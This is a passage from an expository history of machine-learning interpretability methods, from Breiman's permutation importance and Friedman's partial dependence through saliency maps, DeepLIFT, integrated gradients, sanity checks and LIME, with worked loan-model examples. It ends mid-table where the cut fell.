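A random forest grows many trees, each on a random sample of the data, and combines their predictions by vote. Boosting adds small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that remain. Each path through a tree is easy to read, but a prediction that combines paths through a thousand trees is hard to follow.

Breiman's answer was to damage one feature and see how much worse the forest became. In 2001 Breiman, in *Random Forests*, took the examples that each tree had not seen during training, which he called out-of-bag examples. He shuffled the values of one feature among them, so that each example got somebody else's value, and ran them through the tree again. If e is the forest's error rate on the intact out-of-bag examples and eⱼ is its error rate after shuffling feature j, the permutation importance is the percentage increase

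Iⱼ = 100 × (eⱼ − e) / e.

One of his datasets held the votes of 435 members of Congress on 16 issues, and the task was to tell Republicans from Democrats. Shuffling the votes on issue 4 tripled the error rate. A forest that used only that issue had an error rate of 4.3%, about the same as a forest that used all sixteen.

Permutation importance measures how much a forest's error rises when a feature's values are shuffled, not how much it would rise if the forest were retrained without that feature. In Breiman's example using diabetes data, variable 2 ranked as the most important, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest with variable 2 alone had an error rate of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 reduced this only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman explains that variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2. If two features are identical, the forest relies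 on both, so shuffling either one raises the error. But if we removed one and trained a new forest, the other would take its place and the error would hardly change. Someone deciding which medical test to stop paying for needs to know the error after retraining, which permutation importance doesn't measure.

Breiman called the method "only a beginning" and soon changed it. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, he and Adele Cutler decided in 2003 that the error rate was too volatile with many variables. They recommended measuring the drop in the margin instead. The margin is the probability the forest gives to the right class minus the highest probability it gives to any wrong one.

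We can divide a linear model's score among its features. Permutation importance instead measures how much a feature helps the model to be right across a whole dataset. We need the correct answers to compute it, and we can't use it to explain why an applicant's score is 5.

### Partial dependence and its causal reading

Friedman wanted to recover something like the curves of an additive model from a boosted one. His partial dependence function takes a value v for feature j, gives that value to every example in the training data, leaves the other features alone, and averages the model's outputs:

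F̄ⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ F(v, xᵢ,₋ⱼ),

where xᵢ,₋ⱼ stands for all the features of example i except feature j. Plotting F̄ⱼ(v) against v gives one curve per feature, and the method works for any model that we can run.

A model that has learned the borrowers' default rates exactly computes F = 0.1 + 0.2·X + 0.5·Z. If we give every borrower a missed payment, the average prediction is 0.55. If we remove all the missed payments, it is 0.35, a gap of 0.2. Friedman also considered averaging over only the borrowers who actually have the value in question, which gives the raw gap of 0.5 again. He rejected this because it mixes the model's dependence on a feature with that feature's associations with the others. His own average, over all borrowers, also recovers the curves of an additive model up to a constant, which the alternative generally does not.

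Pearl's back-door formula gave the same numbers, 0.55 and 0.35, in the previous section. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, show that his formula and the partial dependence formula are the same whenever the model's output is the expected outcome and the variables to adjust for are all the other features. They call this "a curious coincidence". It is not evidence that partial dependence came from causal inference, because Friedman justified his average by what it does for additive and multiplicative models, and people noticed the equivalence afterwards.

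Zhao and Hastie require a model that predicts well before the curve can show an effect in the world, because the model has to come close to the real relationship. They also require enough knowledge of the subject to draw a causal diagram. In that diagram, all the other features together must pass Pearl's back-door test, so the feature of interest can't affect any of them. They call this condition "fairly strong", since a typical data table contains both causes and effects.

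Zhao and Hastie use house prices in 506 areas around Boston as an example. They assume that air pollution doesn't influence any of the other predictors, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that those predictors block all the back-door paths. Three models then suggest that prices barely respond to pollution until it reaches a fairly high level, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie decline to say whether the drop is causal, because an unmeasured confounder could also produce it.

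The condition fails in data on 398 cars. The cars' country of origin affects their engine size, and American engines were on average more than twice as large as European or Japanese ones. A plain comparison shows Japanese cars going much farther on a gallon. If we change only the origin column and leave engine size alone, the difference is much smaller. The plain comparison estimates the total effect of origin, assuming that nothing else causes both origin and mileage. The second comparison estimates only the part of the effect that doesn't pass through engine size or the other columns. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) states the general result that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects on the model's output, meaning the effect of changing one variable while the others keep the values they had before the change.

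Partial dependence is also an average, so it can hide differences between examples. In the loan example with the shared two points, a missed payment adds 2 points for applicants without high debt and 4 for those with it. If the two groups are equally large, the partial dependence curve rises by 3, which is wrong for every applicant. In 2015 Alex Goldstein and colleagues proposed individual conditional expectation, which shows these differences by drawing a separate curve for each example.

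### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tested machine learning as a way to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. One method learned readable rules, including a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that doctors knew asthma made pneumonia dangerous, so they usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that these patients died less often than average. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. The pattern in the data was real, but a hospital that used it to choose which patients to send home would have discharged some of those in most danger.

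The project's neural networks were its most accurate models and had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they chose logistic regression, a linear model for the log odds, because they couldn't find out what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, the networks might have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk.

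Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M, an additive model with a few added terms for pairs of features, to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its asthma term was negative, as before. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also negative, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. Because the model is a sum, an expert can set a term to zero or redraw it without changing the others. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be less reliable, since a related column such as wheezing could pick up part of the pattern.

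The hospital needed to know a patient's risk if it sent her home, or in Pearl's notation, her risk under do(sent home). The data instead showed what happened to patients after doctors had chosen their care, partly because of their asthma. None of the model's 46 features recorded intensive care, so the asthma term combined the danger of the disease with the benefit of the treatment. The curve let people who knew enough medicine to distrust this confounded association see it. But it did not estimate the effect of asthma or of staying at home, and nobody could work out from it how high the corrected term should be. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their other case study, where they write that "the model is not causal".

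Whether the asthma term is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unrepaired model works well for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care patients normally get. The model needs repair only if a hospital uses it to choose that care.

### Should we stop explaining black boxes?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, she says, we could use the explanation and wouldn't need the black box. So every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and we usually don't know which cases those are.

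An explanation can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history.

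This argument is very convincing against surrogate models, which imitate a black box, but less so against attribution in general. We found that the missed payment lowered the loan model's score by 4 by running the model itself with and without it, so the 4 is exact. Rudin would object that explanations of this sort leave out too much. She shows maps of the image regions that a classifier relied on for two labels, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and the maps look essentially the same.

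The most common defense of black boxes is that they predict better, and that worse predictions also harm people. Breiman argued along these lines in 2001. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth when the data are tables of meaningful features. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. She and her colleagues gained more by reading their models to find and correct mistakes in the data. She also reports that a list of three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

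Caruana and colleagues' results mostly support her. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random patient who survived.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
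| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

On another pneumonia dataset in the 1990s, however, a neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. The gap is large, but an additive model might have made it much smaller. All of these results are at least a decade old, so they don't show how additive models compare with today's best black boxes for tables. Rudin says she has not yet met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) calls it unclear whether one is ever necessary. Neither statement shows that black boxes are unnecessary, and Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision.

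Readable models can also grow too big to read. The readmission model has 4,456 terms. Instead of going through them all, Caruana and colleagues looked at three patients and listed the six terms that raised each one's risk most. For one patient, the top four were the number of inpatient stays ever, in the last twelve months, in the last six and in the last three, with scores of 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 in log odds. Together these triple the patient's odds of readmission. But the four counts overlap, so a slightly different model could have divided the credit among them quite differently. A doctor would read this list much like the output of an attribution method, but the additive model has the advantage that its scores are the actual steps of the calculation.

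### What later explainers borrowed

The explainers that Rudin objects to use the forms of readable models. SHAP explains a prediction as a constant plus one term per feature, which is the form of an additive model. Lundberg and Lee don't cite Hastie and Tibshirani, so the documents show a resemblance but don't establish that SHAP took this form from additive models. LIME fits a sparse linear model, one in which most coefficients are zero, near a single input. In 2018 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin followed LIME with anchors, which explain a prediction with a short if-then rule.

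A readable form fits a black box less well than it fits a model built in that form. If the four kinds of applicant in our loan table are equally common, the closest additive model gives them scores of −0.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 4.5 instead of the true 0, 2, 1 and 5. Every score is off by half a point because a sum of separate terms for each feature can't capture the two points that depend on both features together. An explainer can avoid this error by describing one applicant at a time, since some set of terms will always add up to her score, but the terms then change from one applicant to the next.

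## How did derivatives become explanations of neural network predictions?

A linear model has one coefficient per feature, the same for every input. A neural network has a slope, or derivative, for each feature, which can vary from input to input and shows how fast the output would change if that feature changed slightly. Around 2010, researchers began to offer these slopes as explanations of individual predictions. They take little computation, but the slope can be zero for a feature that clearly mattered, and several of the best-known attribution methods began as attempts to fix this.

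### The slope at one input

Sensitivity analysis is the practice of nudging the inputs to a calculation to see how far the result moves. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, describe their method as similar in spirit. (A journal published the paper in 2010.) If p(x) is the probability that a model gives to one of two classes, their explanation of the prediction at x₀ is the gradient

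∇p(x₀) = (∂p/∂x₁, …, ∂p/∂x_d),

which lists the slope for each feature at x₀. A positive slope means that raising the feature a little would raise the probability.

Baehrens and colleagues mainly tested their method on a model that predicts whether a chemical causes mutations in DNA. They described 6,512 compounds by counting 142 kinds of molecular fragment in each, trained the model on 2,000 of them and computed slopes for the other 4,512. Chemists already knew of ten fragments that tend to make a compound mutagenic and five that tend to counteract this. When they ranked all 142 fragments by average slope, nine of the ten harmful ones were near the top. The five protective ones had an average rank of 138.

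Epoxides usually make a compound mutagenic, but chemists had known since the 1980s that steroids are an exception. Almost all the steroids with epoxides had slopes just below zero for that fragment, while almost all the other compounds with epoxides had positive slopes. A single importance score for the whole dataset, like Breiman's permutation importance, would not have shown this difference.

Some classifiers output only a label, which has no useful slope, so Baehrens's team fitted a smooth approximation of the classifier and differentiated that. A harder problem, which they acknowledged, is that the probability can reach its maximum in the middle of a cluster of similar examples, where every slope is zero even though some features obviously matter. Second derivatives can show which features matter there, but they are also zero if the probability is completely flat around the input.

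### Saliency maps

A neural network computes its output in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and usually passes the sum through a simple function. In image networks, this function is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a sum z into max(0, z).

Training needs the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. Backpropagation finds them all in one sweep from the output back towards the input, multiplying the slopes along each route and adding up the routes. If the sweep starts from the output instead of the loss and continues to the input, it gives the slope for every feature. (Other methods use the slopes for internal neurons, or add up the slopes for the weights over the course of training.)

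We can do this by hand for the loan model from the first section, which we can write as f = 2·x₁ + x₂ + 2p, where p = x₁·x₂. The applicant at (1, 1) has both a missed payment and high debt. The missed payment affects the score directly, with slope 2, and through p, with slope 2 × 1 = 2, so its total slope is 4. The slope for debt is 1 + 2 = 3, so the gradient is (4, 3).

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to photographs. In a linear model, they argued, the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

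S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

Here S_c is the network's score for class c, such as "dog". Each pixel has one slope each for red, green and blue, and they took the largest of the three, ignoring signs. In the resulting picture, called a saliency map, brighter pixels have steeper slopes. They credit Baehrens's paper with a similar technique, so this line of descent is documented.

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps could be used to locate objects by entering a 2013 competition to draw boxes around the objects in photographs. They outlined each object using the brightest and dimmest parts of its saliency map. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained their network only on labels, without the example boxes the winner used. They beat their own entry from the year before, which was trained on boxes and had an error rate of 50.0%.

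This is good evidence that the pixels with the largest gradients tend to lie on the object, but weaker evidence that they explain the label, because a network can recognize a boat partly from the water around it. Simonyan and colleagues describe these high-gradient pixels as the ones that need to change least to affect the score most. They are describing how the score would change if the image changed, but somebody who asks for an attribution usually wants to know how much each pixel contributed to the image's current score.

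### Covering part of the picture

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a network was recognizing the object in a photograph or its surroundings. They covered one part of the image at a time with a gray square and recorded the probability of the correct class, a method now called occlusion. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball" because the picture also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

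Zeiler and Fergus call occlusion a sensitivity analysis too, but it compares two outputs instead of computing a slope. The gray square is the baseline, and someone has to choose its size and color. Occlusion is also slower. Zhang and colleagues point out that perturbing d features one at a time takes at least d runs of the model, while a gradient takes one backward pass.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value. On the loan model it gives scores of 4 and 3, the same as removing each feature in turn, because the model is linear in each feature separately. So it also counts the two shared points twice, and its scores add up to 7 instead of 5.

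Zeiler and Fergus also ran networks in reverse, using what they called a deconvnet, to reconstruct the pattern in the image that had activated a given neuron. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is almost the same as computing a gradient, differing only in how the backward pass handles ReLUs. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues combined the two ReLU rules into a third method, guided backpropagation.

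- The gradient passes a signal back through a ReLU if the ReLU's input was positive when the network processed the image.
- The deconvnet passes the signal back if the signal itself is positive.
- Guided backpropagation passes it back only if both are positive.

Guided backpropagation makes very sharp pictures, which helped to make it popular.

### When the slope is zero

Sundararajan and colleagues use a tiny network to show what goes wrong with slopes:

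f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient attributes nothing to x, and multiplying by the input doesn't help because 0 × 2 is still 0. Yet x, the only feature, accounts for the whole increase of 1 from the baseline x = 0. This problem is called saturation. When a network's score for "fireboat" is already near its maximum, small changes to the fireboat may barely affect it, and the score may be most sensitive to irrelevant pixels.

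Removing x works here, since the output falls from 1 to 0. But removal fails when two features can each saturate the output alone. For example, at (1, 1), both slopes of f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) are 0, and removing either feature leaves the output at 1. Removal fails in the same way for Suzy and Billy's bottle, which would have broken even without Suzy's rock.

### Passing scores backwards

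Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues published in 2015, replaces slopes with shares. It starts with the output score and hands it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its score, called its relevance, among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. In its basic form, the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ,

where aᵢ is the output of neuron i and wᵢⱼ is the weight on its connection to neuron j. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the output.

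LRP is closer to the gradient than it looks. Sarpong and Commey note that in ReLU networks without biases, a standard version of LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input. Doubling every input to such a network doubles its output, so the output can't saturate by leveling off as the input moves away from zero. The network in the saturation example does have biases. At x = 2, its only hidden neuron outputs zero, so LRP's basic rule has no contribution to trace back to x.

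DeepLIFT, by Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues, solves this by comparing every neuron with its value on a reference input. They introduced it in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which cites Bach's paper, and developed it further in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). For each neuron, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule divides the change in output by the change in the sum that went in, and uses this ratio, the multiplier, where backpropagation would use a slope. With x = 0 as the reference and x = 2 as the input, the saturation example goes like this:

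1. The sum inside the ReLU, 1 − x, changes from 1 to −1, a change of −2.
2. The ReLU's output changes from 1 to 0, a change of −1. Its multiplier is −1 / −2 = 0.5.
3. The output f subtracts the ReLU's output, and the sum subtracts x. The multiplier from x to f is therefore (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5.
4. Since x changed by 2, its attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole rise in f.

DeepLIFT takes one backward pass, and its attributions always add up to the difference between the network's output and the reference output. When two features together saturate the output, it gives each of them 0.5.

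Sundararajan's team found a fault in both methods. Consider these two networks:

A(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

B(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

Networks A and B give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), where both give 1, DeepLIFT with (0, 0) as the reference attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in network A, but 2 and −1 in network B. The attributions differ because the chain rule, which lets backpropagation multiply slopes through intermediate steps, does not generally hold for ratios of large changes. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an attribution should depend only on what the function computes, a requirement they call implementation invariance. This seems right for somebody who wants to know why a loan application failed, but less obviously right for a researcher studying how a network works inside, who might want different answers for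 A and B.

### Averaging over noise, and looking higher up

Saliency maps also look speckled, with bright pixels scattered in places that seem meaningless to people. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the slopes fluctuate too quickly to be informative. They added so little noise to an image that a person could not see any difference, and found that the slopes for a single pixel still changed a great deal. Their remedy was to make n noisy copies of the image and average the maps:

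M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise).

Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little further visible difference. Baehrens and colleagues had already suggested averaging the slopes in a small window around an input, to reduce the effect of outliers in the training data. Smilkov and colleagues cite them for the gradient map but not for the averaging.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye on a random sample of 200 images, because nobody knows what the correct map is. They concede that the speckles might be accurate if the network relies on scattered pixels, in which case SmoothGrad would make the map clearer but less accurate. SmoothGrad also does not solve saturation. In the example above, small amounts of noise around x = 2 almost never reach the sloping part of the curve.

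Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, avoids much of the noise by stopping the backward pass early. An image network's later layers contain feature maps, coarse grids that show where in the image a certain pattern appears. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer and does the following:

1. Compute the slope of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
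2. Average the slopes over each map. This gives map k a weight αₖ.
3. Add up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replace negative totals with zero: max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

The result is a blurry patch over the region that supports the class. According to *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), people usually choose the last layer because it offers the best compromise between meaning and location. To recover detail, Selvaraju's team multiplied the patch by a guided backpropagation map and called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

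### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a method that would give credit to saturated features and still depend only on the function. They took the slope at every point on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and averaged:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the actual input. In the saturation example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the average slope is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

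For the loan applicant, both inputs equal α along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The slope for the missed payment is 2 + 2α, which averages 3, and the slope for debt is 1 + 2α, which averages 2. Integrated gradients therefore gives attributions of (3, 2), which add up to 5 and split the two shared points equally.

In practice, a computer adds up slopes at a finite number of points. Sundararajan's team found that 20 to 300 were usually enough, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. With 20 steps, their formula gives our applicant 3.05 and 2.05, which add up to 2% too much. The correct total is the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, so anyone can check the error and add more steps if needed.

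They defend the method with axioms, which are conditions that they think any attribution should meet:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. A feature that the function doesn't depend on gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that always give the same output get the same attributions.
- **Linearity.** The attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions.
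- **Completeness.** The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- **Symmetry.** Two features that play identical roles, and have the same values in the input and the baseline, get the same score.

A curved path from baseline to input would also satisfy the first four, as would a path that changes one feature at a time. For our applicant, changing the missed payment first gives (2, 3), and changing debt first gives (4, 1). Symmetry is supposed to single out the straight line, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers have found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims. It offers four sets of conditions that single out the method within certain classes. One set also requires that rescaling a feature or shifting its zero point not affect the scores.

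The axioms came from economics. Suppose several towns share a water system, and the cost depends on how much each uses. A rule that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974 charges each town its marginal cost, averaged as everyone's usage grows in proportion from zero to its actual level. If we replace usage with features and cost with the model's output, we get integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues point out this match and write that the cost-sharing literature inspired their axiomatic framework. They also use a theorem from a 2004 paper on cost sharing by Eric Friedman (not the Friedman of partial dependence), which proves that only path methods satisfy certain of the axioms.

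The rule behind SHAP, which averages each feature's contribution over the orders in which features can be added, also appears in the cost-sharing literature. It agrees with integrated gradients on the loan model, but not on min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from baseline to input, while averaging over orders gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

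Integrated gradients can help find faults in a model. In a network that classified questions by the kind of answer they needed, the name "Charles" triggered a prediction of a yes-or-no answer. In a chemistry network, several atoms with different neighbors received identical attributions, which led Sundararajan's team to a flaw in the network's design. Both faults could be checked independently, so they are better evidence for the method than an attractive picture.

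With a black baseline, however, a black pixel gets a score of exactly zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0. So if a network correctly recognizes a black ball on a white background, the ball's pixels all score zero. Another problem is that the straight line passes through inputs that could never occur, such as an applicant with half a missed payment, and the attribution depends on how the model behaves on those inputs.

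### Do the maps depend on the model?

Many people had judged these methods by whether the maps looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests of whether the maps would change if the model were nonsense.

In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new map with the original after each step. They also tried randomizing one layer at a time while leaving the others unchanged. The largest network, Inception v3, classified photographs into a thousand categories, and they randomized it in 17 stages. The others were small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

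In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained small networks until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the right labels. They argue that if somebody assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stay the same, the explanations had nothing to do with the diagnoses.

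Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, even when every weight in the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which finds sharp boundaries in an image without a trained model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized many layers, and the maps still scored as similar to the originals on measures that ignored the sign of the scores. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because both methods multiply gradients by the pixel values. Multiplying random gradients by a white digit on a black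 background still produces a visible digit. An analyst who looked only at the picture could easily accept a map from a network trained on random labels.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's results depend on the images and the task. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another learned to name the digit, so a good map should highlight a different object for each network. Guided backpropagation did this, and its maps also differed from those of a random network, so it passed the modified test, as did the plain gradient. One plausible reason the images matter is that when a picture contains a single object, a good explanation and an edge detector will both highlight it. This is a strong objection to dismissing guided backpropagation altogether, though it doesn't explain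 away the maps that stayed the same when the weights became random.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that DeepLIFT and all the methods that leave the gradient unmodified were sensitive to the weights. The results also depended on how the random weights were chosen.

Passing is also weak evidence in favor of a method. A method that scrambled the network's weights into a pattern of dots would pass the first test easily while explaining nothing. The work of Adebayo and colleagues can only rule methods out for certain tasks, which is how they present it, but people have sometimes used it to support stronger claims. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the first test to HiT, an image classifier built as a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The maps changed a great deal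 when the weights were randomized. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test supports only the claim that the maps depend on the weights.

The methods that survive also disagree with each other. According to Sarpong and Commey, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods across four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features in the same order. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because the methods use different baselines and rules for shared credit.

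### What this work owes to causal inference

Five of the founding papers cite nothing by Neyman, Rubin, Holland or Pearl: Baehrens's paper on gradients, Zeiler and Fergus's on occlusion, Simonyan's on saliency maps, the first DeepLIFT paper (*Not Just a Black Box*) and the one on integrated gradients. Simonyan's paper has 13 references, almost all of them on computer vision and neural networks. *Not Just a Black Box* has seven, on neural networks and ways of visualizing them.

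Baehrens and colleagues come closest. They discuss earlier work on explaining the conclusions of Bayesian networks, diagrams of probabilities that Pearl helped to develop, but they cite it for the idea of leaving out a piece of evidence to see how the conclusion changes. They also mention Hampel's influence functions from robust statistics as related to their method. Sundararajan and colleagues say that people assign blame using "counterfactual intuition", without citing anyone.

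Still, these methods measure what Holland or Pearl would recognize as a causal effect. Occlusion grays out part of the input and leaves the rest unchanged, which is an intervention on the input of a fixed model. A slope is the effect of a very small intervention of the same kind, divided by the size of the change. But these are effects on the model's output. The bank's model of missed payments had a slope of 0.5, while a missed payment actually raised the risk of default by only 0.2, and nobody could have learned that from the model's derivatives.

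## How does LIME explain a model it cannot see inside?

Most of the methods in the previous section need a network's gradients or internal values. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, only needs to run the model. It makes altered copies of an input and records the model's output for each one. It then fits a small linear model to these results and uses the coefficients as the explanation.

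LIME's linear model is a local surrogate, which means it approximates the complex model only near the input we want to explain. Researchers had earlier built global surrogates, which approximate a complex model on all inputs.

### Imitating a whole network

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree to imitate a trained neural network. An ordinary tree runs short of data near the bottom, because each question splits the remaining examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating new examples that match the answers leading to the current point in the tree, then labelling them with the network. It used at least 1,000 examples to choose each question.

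Fidelity is how often the tree and the network agree. To decide which branch n to extend next, TREPAN picks the one with the largest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the share of cases that arrive at that branch. With no more than 15 questions, the trees agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of test cases across four datasets. On heart disease data, the network was right 84.5% of the time, TREPAN's tree 81.8%, and a tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data only 71.0%. So it was better to learn a tree from the network than from the patients' records. But TREPAN's tree disagreed with the network about 6% of the patients, which is Rudin's objection to surrogates.

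In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko explained single predictions of any classifier by removing one attribute value at a time. To remove a value, they averaged the model's output over all the values the attribute could take, weighted by how common each value is. Suppose the four kinds of applicant in our loan example are equally common. Removing the missed payment lowers the score from 5 to 3, the average of 5 and 1, so the missed payment gets 2 points. Debt gets 1.5 by the same method. These scores don't satisfy completeness, since they add up to 3.5 while the applicant is only 3 points above the average of 2.

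In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin list Craven and Shavlik, Baehrens's paper on gradients and a 2015 paper by Ivan Sanchez and colleagues as earlier attempts to explain a model by learning a simpler one from its predictions. They credit Baehrens's team with a similar intuition about keeping explanations local, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper with exploring how to perturb inputs. They don't cite the 2008 paper, but the 2010 paper does, so the 2008 paper could have influenced LIME indirectly.

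### The algorithm

LIME describes an input by a list x′ of parts that are either on (1) or off (0). For a text, each part is a word, whatever form the text takes inside the classifier. For an image, each part is a superpixel, a patch of similar neighboring pixels, and switching it off turns it gray. To explain the output f(x), LIME does the following:

1. Choose at random how many parts to keep, and then which ones. This gives a new on/off list z′.
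2. Turn z′ back into a real input z, such as the text without the missing words, and run the model to get f(z).
3. Give the sample a weight that falls with its distance D from the original input: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). This weighting function is called the kernel, and σ is its width.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and then fit the surrogate g.

The surrogate is the simple model that minimizes

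Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

The sum is the squared error on the samples, with nearby samples counting for more. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. For linear surrogates, it is zero if at most K coefficients are nonzero and infinite otherwise, which limits the explanation to K parts.

Finding the best K parts exactly would mean trying too many combinations, so LIME uses a shortcut called K-Lasso. The lasso is a form of regression that penalizes large coefficients and pushes many of them to exactly zero. K-Lasso uses it to choose K parts, then fits those parts again without the lasso's penalty. (Datamodels, a later method of data attribution, switch training examples on and off instead of words.)

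In 2016, LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 samples. Explaining a prediction about an image took about ten minutes. Ribeiro's team acknowledged that turning parts of an input on and off can't reveal every reason for a prediction. For instance, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", graying out patches won't show why.

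### Fitting the loan model

With two features there are only four on/off lists, so we can use them all. Let D² be the number of features that are switched off, and choose σ so that each one halves the weight. With no penalty, the best-fitting surrogate is

g = −8/9 + (10/3)·z₁ + (7/3)·z₂.

| Missed payment (z₁) | High debt (z₂) | Model f | Weight | Surrogate g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
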